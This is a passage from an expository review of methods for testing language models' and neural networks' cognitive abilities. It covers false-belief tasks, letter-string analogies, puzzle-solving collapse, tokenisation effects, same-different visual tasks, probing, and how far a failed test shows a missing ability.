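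Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the effect of "thinks" to ordinary usage. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went", so "Alex thinks that Bo went" suggests that he may not have. They also found a pattern of internal activity linked to "think" and changed the models' answers by manipulating it, which is stronger evidence than the correlation between wording and score. The word has a similar effect on people, who also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, though the difference is much smaller than in the models. A true-belief error after "thinks" may therefore reflect a sensible reading of the word rather than a failure to follow who saw what.

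Even a balanced score does not show whether a model uses anything specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied this mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found attention heads that track when a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same heads responded in tasks about out-of-date photographs, which involve no beliefs, and in tasks with no natural language. The model's success is still real, since tracking such differences is a large part of what a false-belief test requires, but it is weak evidence of a separate ability to reason about minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

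### What CogBattery's check questions add

Hou and colleagues gave 54 open models the false-belief stories from Strachan and colleagues' study and used the earlier participants' scores for comparison.

| Questions | People | Average of the 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, when the character is mistaken | 98% | 77% |
| Belief, when the character is right | 99% | 89% |
| Check questions | 67% | 30% |

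The models did poorly on the check questions, so some of their correct answers about beliefs may not have come from following the stories closely. But people also missed a third of these questions, so one wrong answer is only weak evidence that a respondent didn't understand.

The averages also cover models ranging from under 1 billion to 141 billion parameters. Of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters that answered directly, only two did worse than people on the false-belief stories. The number of models that answered all 14 main questions correctly ranged from 16 to 34, depending on how the researchers presented the questions.

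Some scores could be lower because models declined to guess. Hou and colleagues counted 238 false-belief replies as wrong because their scoring program found no location in them. Such a reply might be a refusal to guess, a badly formatted answer or nonsense, and the total does not show how many there were of each.

Another of their tests shows how poorly a model's statements can reflect the evidence it has. People and models answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The result was 71% for people and 57% for models, where 50% is chance. When they replaced the models' ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to the two answers, the figure rose to about 71% for the 48 models they could score. A model that states the same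 confidence every time may still have information about which of its answers are right.

### Games that force a choice

A player in a game cannot answer that the opponent's intentions are unclear. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games in which the player gains by anticipating an opponent. In one, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices over 150 rounds.

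Some models played with an ordinary prompt. Others were prompted to predict the employer's next move, and that prediction determined the best choice.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, prediction prompt | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
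| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

The 67 human players earned more than each of the three older models did with the ordinary prompt. GPT-5 did about as well as people, as did GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt.

A higher payoff after a prompt to think about the opponent is not enough to show that the player understands the opponent. GPT-4.1 may have had an ability that the ordinary prompt did not reveal, since its predictions were better than chance. But Gemini and DeepSeek also earned much more, even though they could not predict the employer. The new procedure may have helped them by making the step from prediction to choice for them, or by making their play less repetitive. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, although this correlation is rough because there were only eight groups of players.

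The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters replacing the three names so that the models could not rely on familiar associations. Players faced three programs that reasoned about their opponent to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted to each program and outperformed the 184 human players. This shows that a model can act on its predictions, not only describe beliefs in stories. The comparison with people is less fair, because people had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models received the history in their prompts.

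### Controls to include

Each false-belief story should have a true-belief version that differs only in what makes the belief true. Swapping the objects and places as well ensures that no word is always the right answer. Half of the questions should use "thinks", and half should be about an action, such as where the character will go. Researchers should report hits and false alarms separately before combining them into a sensitivity score. They should also test people on the same versions, since people's errors can reveal that a supposedly trivial change is confusing.

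Researchers should ask some respondents what the character knew and others which possibility is likelier. They should include stories that support each possibility and some that support neither, and reverse the order of the options. Asking the question without a story, as the referee did, also shows which answer the model tends to give before it has any evidence.

Researchers should tell people and models alike whether "can't tell" is an acceptable answer, then count right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and unusable replies separately. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* used a similar scheme for false-belief answers, with one category for replies such as "I don't know" and another for places the story never mentioned. If a model gives 50 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 48 abstentions, it is right on 50% of all questions but 96% of those it answered.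 Both figures are needed because a respondent can raise the second by answering only the easy questions.

Together, the three controls distinguish explanations that look the same in a single score:

| Explanation | Direct question, belief false | Direct question, belief true | Likelihood question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands but has a strict criterion | Many abstentions, few errors | Many abstentions, few errors | Right for both kinds of story |
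| Tends to attribute false beliefs | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Right for false beliefs, wrong for true ones |
| Cannot make the inference | Abstentions or guesses | Abstentions or guesses | Near chance when the two kinds are combined |

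## Computation, tools and input format in reasoning tests

GPT-4 sometimes appeared to misunderstand other minds because it did not give a definite answer. Reasoning tests can hide an ability in other ways. A model may have to answer before it has done enough computation, keep track of things that a person would work out on paper, or use an unsuitable input format. Critics have blamed one of these causes for several well-known failures, and were often partly right.

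### Letter strings in an unfamiliar alphabet

In an ordinary letter-string problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so most people answer i j k m. A harder version supplies its own alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

In a reordered alphabet where n follows t and s follows c, if b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c changes to p d i s. Other problems move the last letter forward two places. If q a h v changes to q a h m, skipping g, then k w b f changes to k w b t, skipping z.

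Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022; journal version 2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 students analogy problems that used the ordinary alphabet. The problems involved six kinds of change, including removing a repeated letter, repairing a sequence and sorting one. Some also switched from letters to numbers, or from a forward sequence to a backward one. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', and both tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem.

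Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested larger steps and a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but GPT-3's accuracy fell on every kind of change except removing a repeated letter, the only one that does not depend on alphabetical order.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and recruited 263 people for comparison. On the simplest problems, the unfamiliar alphabets lowered mainly the models' scores. People averaged 75% on these problems across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly, with people at 26% and GPT-4 at 20%.

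#### The reply about counting

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) tested whether trouble with counting positions explained the models' errors. They gave shuffled-alphabet problems to 196 people and to GPT-4 with and without the ability to run code. GPT-4 did much worse than people when it couldn't run code and about as well as they did when it could.

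For the problem that begins with q a h v, GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions, though nobody had told it to use code or mentioned positions. The code returned 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the letters before the change, and 12, 13, 14 and 17 after it. GPT-4 itself inferred from these numbers that the last letter moves two places, and it applied this rule to the other string. On one kind of problem it got nine out of ten wrong because it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step.

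The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Either the code or the written reasoning could therefore explain the improvement. A third version, with written reasoning but no code, would have helped to separate their effects. The version with code also attempted only 120 problems.

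Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting. They argue that a solver only needs to know which letter comes next, and that the inventors of letter-string problems deliberately kept arithmetic out of them. Webb and colleagues concede that people don't need code to solve these problems.

This concession shows that GPT-4 and people reach the answer differently, but it does not show that GPT-4 cannot reason by analogy, because people can do many things unaided that are not part of analogical reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell have better evidence from a control task in which models only had to name the next or previous letter in a rearranged alphabet. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and the previous one 97% of the time when letters had moved. Trouble with counting is therefore a poor explanation for its errors on problems with a step of one, but a reasonable one for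 larger steps.

Another of their experiments used grids of numbers instead of an alphabet. Each grid had one number missing, and they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the gap, so it had not simply misread the grid. But they prompted it to give only the answer, as briefly as possible, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have done better if it had written out its reasoning first.

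#### Newer models and the answer key

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, reported results for five newer models on Webb and colleagues' shuffled alphabet:

| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
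| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People in the earlier study averaged 51.5% with a step of two. A shuffled alphabet is therefore no longer an obstacle for the best of these models. The reason is less clear, because Long and colleagues do not mention whether the models could run code, and the problems had been public for years.

Some of the remaining errors, by people as well as models, may be reasonable answers. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w in the shuffled alphabet, and the solver must change h r q a j. The official answer is j r q a h, which follows the rule of sorting the letters. But the first change also swaps the second and fourth letters, and applying that rule gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule like this one, including all ten of its errors on repairing a sequence with a step of two. Long and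 colleagues accepted only the official answer, and three of their five models scored lowest on those problems. Accepting any valid rule might raise those scores considerably.

### How much a model can compute before it answers

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. A model that has to answer in one word therefore gets the same number of sequential steps for a hard question as for an easy one. People can pause before they speak, so the nearest human equivalent is answering under a strict time limit.

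Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. In these problems each step depends on the last, as when following a ball under five cups through a long list of swaps. Written reasoning removes this limit. If the model writes "the ball is now under cup 3", those words become part of the input for the next token, so the model can continue from there. A model with 80 layers that writes 500 tokens before answering can perform up to 40,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 80.

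The effect is still large in recent models. *PotARCin* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on coloured-grid puzzles, and its full-task accuracy fell from 37.6% to 21.8% without a reasoning budget. On the letter-string problems with a step of one, GPT-5.4 scored 89% at its lowest reasoning setting and 99% at its highest. Unlike retraining, changing these settings doesn't alter what a model has learned, so a better answer at a higher setting is evidence about the same model.

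Written reasoning adds text as well as computation, and the text itself might help, for example by bringing related facts into the prompt. An experimental model built by Geiping and colleagues can add computation without adding text. It is *recurrent*, meaning that it can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Millière and Rathkopf describe its response to a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but has to get larger jars because something was "too big". After a few internal steps, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". After more steps, still without writing anything, it gave the higher probability to "glow sticks", which is correct.

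The model's scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of internal steps. This is stronger evidence than a single reversal between two options, which could be luck.

More computation does not always help. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a long string. Models typically gave exact counts up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens but left the median limit unchanged.

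Dai and Fan suggest that a written note helps a model only if it can tell which item the note belongs to, which it can't do when the items are identical. The letters of a shuffled alphabet are all different, so a model can number them one by one. Their result shows how to check the claim that a model failed for lack of computation. If the claim is right, the model should do better with more computation, and if it doesn't, the failure needs another explanation.

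### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple reported that even models trained to reason at length failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
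- **Checker jumping:** Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River crossing:** Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solve puzzles by listing every move, without tools. All three did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

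#### Impossible puzzles and long answers

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so even a model that recognised this would have scored zero.

Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi test measured how much text a model could output. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed earlier, at around eight disks, but some models had written that they were stopping to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy precisely.

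Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, removing the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that models still failed within these limits. On the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. A model that was only saving space would have stopped instead of making an illegal move. Most models also failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

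They defended the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where a teacher wants to see a student work out an integral without software. The ban is reasonable if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out steps unaided. But a failure then shows only that the model cannot carry out the steps reliably, and it might still understand the puzzle. With Lawsen's program, a model could succeed without understanding the puzzle, because the standard solution to Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and the model could write it from memory.

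#### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

A sudden collapse does not require a point at which reasoning stops working. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, its chance of a perfect solution is that probability multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Accuracy on each move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
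| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost never with ten. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not errors on individual moves, because the most probable move can still be wrong.

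#### Later reruns

Models can fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle even when they don't have to give long answers. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Having two copies of the model work together made the results worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

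When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model could take 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

Splitting the task into smaller steps did work for Tower of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had a model make each move in a separate call and used voting to catch mistakes. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error.

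In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that voting does not work for every puzzle. They supplied the solution method and banned tools, so that only execution could fail. In Tower of Hanoi, errors were uncommon and spread fairly evenly, so voting could correct them. In checker jumping, most moves were easy, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time, and voting fails on such moves because most of the votes are wrong. Different models also struggled with largely different moves, which suggests that the moves were not inherently hard.

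Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these moves by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. It ran at a low reasoning setting, and newer models have since replaced it, so these results do not show the limit of what models can do in late 2026.

The reruns partly support both sides. The 2025 models made mistakes in long sequences, and output limits do not explain all of them. But the same kind of model can carry out a very long solution when a surrounding program divides up the work, so the collapse was weak evidence that models could not follow the method. The original study also had no human baseline. A fair baseline would have people write out hundreds of moves without a physical puzzle, and many of them would probably make mistakes too.

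### Numbers split into tokens

The way a model receives a number can make arithmetic harder. Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, tend to keep common strings of characters together. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of 100100100 + 999999. If "100" and "99" are both single tokens, the model may receive:

- 100 | 100 | 100
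- 99 | 99 | 99

The first number is split into groups of three digits and the second into groups of two. The middle "100" stands for 100 thousands, while the middle "99" stands for 99 hundreds, so the model cannot just add the tokens in matching positions. It has to regroup the digits first to get 101,100,099.

Models add much more accurately when the digits are grouped into tokens in a way that suits addition, such as the grouping from the right described earlier. Regrouping the digits is therefore an auxiliary demand in a test of addition. A tester can check for this demand by putting commas or spaces between the digits and rerunning the same sums. Testing the ordinary format still matters for knowing how a model will handle numbers as people normally type them.

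Many current systems can run code, which avoids the problem, but a test that allows code no longer measures the model's own arithmetic. Without code, input format still strongly affects performance on related tasks. In Dai and Fan's counting test, one leading model of 2026 counted up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§).

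Dai and Fan also measured how much such choices affect comparisons between models. Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in counting limits, and differences between formats for 6%. Among six models with similar limits, the figures were 39% and 30%. A single format may therefore be enough to rank a weak model and a strong one correctly, but comparing two similar models requires several.

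### The same puzzle as text and as an image

In the ConceptARC study by Mitchell's group, models given the coloured grids as text sometimes produced the right grid but stated a wrong or unintended rule.

The text format may have encouraged this. As Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, each colour becomes a number, with black as 0, blue as 1, red as 2 and so on. The numbers are meant to be arbitrary labels, but a solver can rank or add them, which makes no sense for colours. For instance, a model might learn to pick the shape with the highest number when the intended rule was to pick the largest shape. People looking at coloured squares would not think of this shortcut.

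The models produced far fewer correct grids from images than from text, but with images they sometimes stated the intended rule and then drew the wrong grid. Scoring only the grids would overrate the models' grasp of the concepts in the text version and underrate it in the image version.

If a test is meant to measure whether a model can find a rule, reading the image and drawing the grid are auxiliary demands. A tester can measure them by giving the model the rule in words and asking it to apply it to a new image. If the model still draws the wrong grid, its errors on the main test are weak evidence that it can't find rules. For the text version, renumbering the colours is a better check than asking for the rule, because the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

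Newer models still perform unevenly on puzzles of this kind. *PotARCin* scores five aspects of each puzzle separately. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% on editing but 67% on definition, so a single score for correct grids would leave out much of what a tester needs to know.

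## Deciding whether a failure shows a missing ability

In the disputes over whether models can solve analogies and puzzles or reason about other minds, someone could usually suggest why a model had failed even though it had the ability. Sceptics object that this makes a claim of competence impossible to refute, because defenders can blame a failure on the wording of the question, then on the format of the numbers, then on the lack of room to write. Dentella and colleagues raised this objection about grammar tests.

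The complaint is fair when an excuse has no limits. A tester can limit the excuse by estimating how often it would apply and checking what else it predicts.

### How much a failure tells

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. For a failed test:

P(able, after a failure) = P(able) × P(fail if able) ÷ [P(able) × P(fail if able) + P(unable) × P(fail if unable)]

Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and expects 95% of systems without the ability to fail the test. The other 5% pass by luck or by a shortcut. If the test is demanding and 40% of systems with the ability also fail it, the probability that a model that fails has the ability is 0.5 × 0.40 ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 30%.

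| Test | Able systems that fail | Chance of ability after a failure | Chance of ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Demanding | 40% | 30% | 92% |
| Useless | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who excuses a failure by blaming a demand of the test is claiming that able systems fail more often than the tester assumed, which is a claim about the second column. If there is no limit on excuses, every test ends up in the bottom row, where the tester learns nothing from either a failure or a pass. A defender who dismisses every failure on a test therefore cannot also cite a success on it as evidence of the ability.

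The conclusion also depends on the tester's starting estimate. A tester who was 90% sure beforehand that the ability was present would still be 79% sure after a failure on the demanding test, but only 32% sure after a failure on the clean one.

Running the same test again gives less evidence than it seems to. Two independent failures on the demanding test would bring the 30% down to 15%. But if a confusing instruction caused the first failure, it will probably cause the second as well, so a test with different demands gives more evidence.

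The hardest figure to estimate is how often systems that have the ability still fail the test. A tester can estimate it by giving the test to people who clearly have the ability, or to models that have passed a cleaner version. The failure rate for people may not apply to models, because a task that is trivial for people may not be trivial for a language model, as Millière and Rathkopf point out.

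### What a valid excuse has to do

An excuse should change these estimates only if it could turn out to be wrong. It has to meet four conditions:

- **It names a demand.** "The test was unfair" is too vague to check. "The model had to count positions" can be checked, and counting is arguably separate from seeing an analogy.
- **It predicts that removing the demand will help.** GPT-4 could name the next letter in a rearranged alphabet, so trouble with counting was a poor excuse for its errors on problems with a step of one.
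- **It predicts which systems or items will suffer most.** If prompting hides knowledge of grammar, for example, the demand gap should be larger in weaker models.
- **It applies equally to people.** Anyone who excuses a model for slipping somewhere in a thousand moves has to excuse a person for the same slip. If people cope with the demand, the defender needs evidence that it is harder for the model.

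If a model scores higher when a task demand is removed, that alone does not show it had the ability all along. If a crude program's score rises as much as the model's, the new version is probably just easier.

An excuse that meets none of these conditions may still be true, but it gives the tester no reason to move from 5% to 30%.

### Same or different

Judging whether two shapes are the same looks like a clean test. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, tested nine small CNNs with two to six convolutional layers on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test. In each of its 23 problems, the solver sorts pictures of simple black outlines by a hidden rule. Some rules concern position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two, and others concern sameness.

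The researchers trained every network on every problem and kept the best score for each problem. The networks learned many of the position rules well but did worse on all the sameness rules, and stayed near chance on some of them. In the hardest problem, one shape was a mirror image of the other. People learned this rule from about six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million.

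The problems used different pictures, which might have explained the difference, so Ricci and colleagues made pictures that worked for both kinds of rule. Each contained small square patterns, and a network had to learn to tell either whether two patterns were identical or whether they were side by side rather than one above the other. With 20 million training pictures, the network learned the position rule quickly in every run. On the sameness rule, accuracy never rose above chance in more than half of the runs once the pictures were above a certain size. Making the patterns larger did not hurt accuracy. The researchers inferred that the network was learning a separate comparison for each arrangement of the patterns. A larger picture allows many more arrangements.

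Firestone used a longer paper by the same three researchers as an example of a deep difference between people and machines. He argued that human limits could not explain the gap, since people did better, and that people and machines had the same two labels. The pictures were simple and not tailored to people. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. He compared the networks to Nim, who still failed at grammar after signs had replaced speech. He accepted that another test might yet reveal the ability. But he also described all the networks as at or near chance on sameness, a stronger claim than the result in the shorter paper.

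#### The networks that learned it

Later feedforward networks did learn to judge sameness. Funke and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes similar work that Messina and colleagues published in 2019, using several pretrained networks. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer pretrained on pictures paired with captions. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) went back to the small network designs of 2018.

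| Study | Network | Training pictures for the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messina and colleagues | Pretrained ResNets and one other network | 400,000 | Above 95% on four sameness problems |
| Funke and colleagues | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 28,000 per problem | Above 90% on all 23 problems |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | Pretrained vision transformer | 6,400 | 97.8% on average with three new kinds of object |
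| Gupta and colleagues | Small CNN, no pretraining | Roughly 90,000 | About 95% with most new types of shape |

The last result depended on *meta-learning*. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the examples it has just seen. Meta-learning trains a copy of the network on a few labelled pictures, here four to ten, and tests it on others. It then adjusts the original network so that training on the first set will lead to fewer errors on the second. A shortcut that works only on the first set therefore doesn't help. Gupta and colleagues also trained the same network designs in the ordinary way on the same pictures, and these networks mostly stayed at chance.

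All of these successes had limits. The ResNet-50 did worse on sameness with only 1,000 pictures, or without its earlier training on ImageNet. Without pretraining, the vision transformer stayed at chance even on new outlines of the kind it had trained on. The pretrained version did much worse in one of its five runs, and it scored 50% on outlines when Tartaglini and colleagues trained it on photographs of objects instead. Three types of shape remained harder for the meta-trained network. Network size also matters, as *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that ResNets exceed 99% on the basic sameness problem, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance.

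#### What the reversal means

The networks of 2018 could not do the hardest problems, and changing the labels would not have helped, so the later results do not show that those networks had a hidden ability. But saying that networks of this kind cannot learn the ability is a much broader claim than saying that these trained networks lacked it, and the small meta-trained CNN refutes that broader claim.

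Firestone's checks covered eyesight, labels and pictures, which are all features of the test, but not the training method. He also treated training inconsistently. When retrained networks used shape, he took this as a sign that they could always have used it. By that standard, the meta-trained networks would show that small CNNs could always judge sameness.

People needed only about six examples, but they had already spent a lifetime looking at things, as they have when they learn a new handwritten character. Funke and colleagues therefore argue that comparing people with a network trained on few pictures reveals almost nothing about how the two process information.

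The small networks may have failed because they had to pick out two objects before comparing them, rather than because they couldn't compare them. This reasonable explanation was already available in 2018. *SpatialSim* notes that the task became easier when Kim, Ricci and Serre removed this demand by feeding each shape into the network separately. The explanation also fits the finding that larger pictures were harder to learn from.

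Neither kind of problem is clearly harder for people. However, *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* found different electrical activity in people's brains during the two tasks, which it attributes to processes such as working memory and attention. People may face the same demand as machines but be better equipped to meet it.

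Even so, this excuse would not have justified calling the networks competent, because judging whether two objects in a picture are the same includes finding them. The experiment with separate shapes is more useful as a diagnosis, because it suggests the networks could learn to compare shapes but had trouble picking them out.

### Looking inside the model

If behaviour doesn't settle whether a model lacks an ability, a tester with access to the model's internal activity can look for the relevant knowledge there. He et al. did this with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. They trained probes to tell the acceptable sentence of a minimal pair from the unacceptable one. On syntax, the probes scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked which sentence was better. Instruction tuning raised the prompted scores for grammar but hardly changed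 the probed ones, as we should expect if the obstacle was understanding the question.

A probe can also do well by learning quirks of the test sentences. He and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on random numbers, with a fixed set for each sentence, and reduced the real score accordingly:

corrected score = probe's score × 2 × (1 − score on random numbers)

If a probe scored 90% on the model's activity and 60% on random numbers, its corrected score would be 72%. This correction detects a probe that has memorised individual sentences, but it would miss one that relies on particular words, because the random numbers contain no information about the words.

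He and colleagues suggest treating the probed score as a reliable ground truth for competence. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), a study of analogy, shows why this is risky. In the study, Llama 3 models ranked passages by how closely they matched a given one. The true matches were phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons in one task, and stories that illustrated the same proverb in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when true matches come near the top.

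| Task | Llama 3 1B, probed | Llama 3 1B, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel phrases | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Stories with the same proverb | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 in the first row is poor evidence that the small model has a skill at analogy it cannot express. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and a program that used only the distance between them scored 0.98, so the probe may have relied on position too. The researchers removed that clue when they prompted the models by shuffling the candidates, so the two tests were not equivalent.

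A network may have relevant information and not use it. The pixels of a picture contain everything needed to tell whether two shapes are the same, yet the small CNNs that received those pixels could not use them to do this. Similarly, one layer of a network may carry information that later layers don't use. A very simple probe helps because it can find only information that is easy to read, but the network may still not use what the probe finds.

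To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information. If a probe finds a pattern of activity that marks a subject as plural, researchers can replace it with the singular pattern just before the model produces the verb. If the model switches from "are" to "is", it was using the pattern. They should also test a random change of the same size, since any large disturbance might alter the answer. If the verb stays the same, the model may not use the pattern, or it may have the same information stored elsewhere.

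An intervention can also show where a failure arises. If changing information inside the model changes which verb it writes but not its answer to a grammar question, the model uses that information to write the verb but not to answer the question.

Internal evidence can mislead for the same reasons as behaviour. Firestone notes that a network's internal activity may differ from human perception because the network and the person received different input, and recommends combining internal and behavioural evidence.

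### Many experiments instead of one

A single test is rarely enough to judge an ability as broad as social or physical reasoning. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly about everyday reasoning. The CogGym system generates the human version of each experiment and the model's prompt from one file, so people and models get closely matched instructions, material and response options.

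Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how well a model's average answers tracked people's, using the squared correlation, R²:

| Material | Best model | Agreement between two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models generally came closer to people, but progress was much slower than on mathematics and coding tests. The newest models in the study date from April 2026, so later ones may do better.

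R² does not capture some differences. A model that rated every act 20 points more blameworthy than people did would still have an R² of 1. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers, and the best models again fell short of the agreement between people.

The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap between models and people. On the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73% and people 79%. This difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that the model differed from people by being more rational. Some models could name the paper an experiment came from, but this did not predict how well they matched people. The researchers also reran 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. The gap on these experiments is real,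 but smaller than it appears in the table.

For a tester, the most important finding may be that the same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic, sometimes within one paper. A low score also does not show a missing ability when a task has no right answer. For video tasks, Wu and colleagues mention poor perception and long input as possible causes of low scores. A tester could examine both by describing the same scenes in text.

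### From claim to verdict

In this invented comparison, a tester wants to know whether a language model can work out the order of events in a story that tells them out of order, as in "Before Ana fed the cat, she posted the letter she had written after the phone call."

She writes down that any method counts if it works on new stories. The model passes if it gets at least 80% of the out-of-order stories right. The human standard is the measured score of 60 adults, who read the same stories with the same instructions and two worked examples. The adults can look back at the text because the model can.

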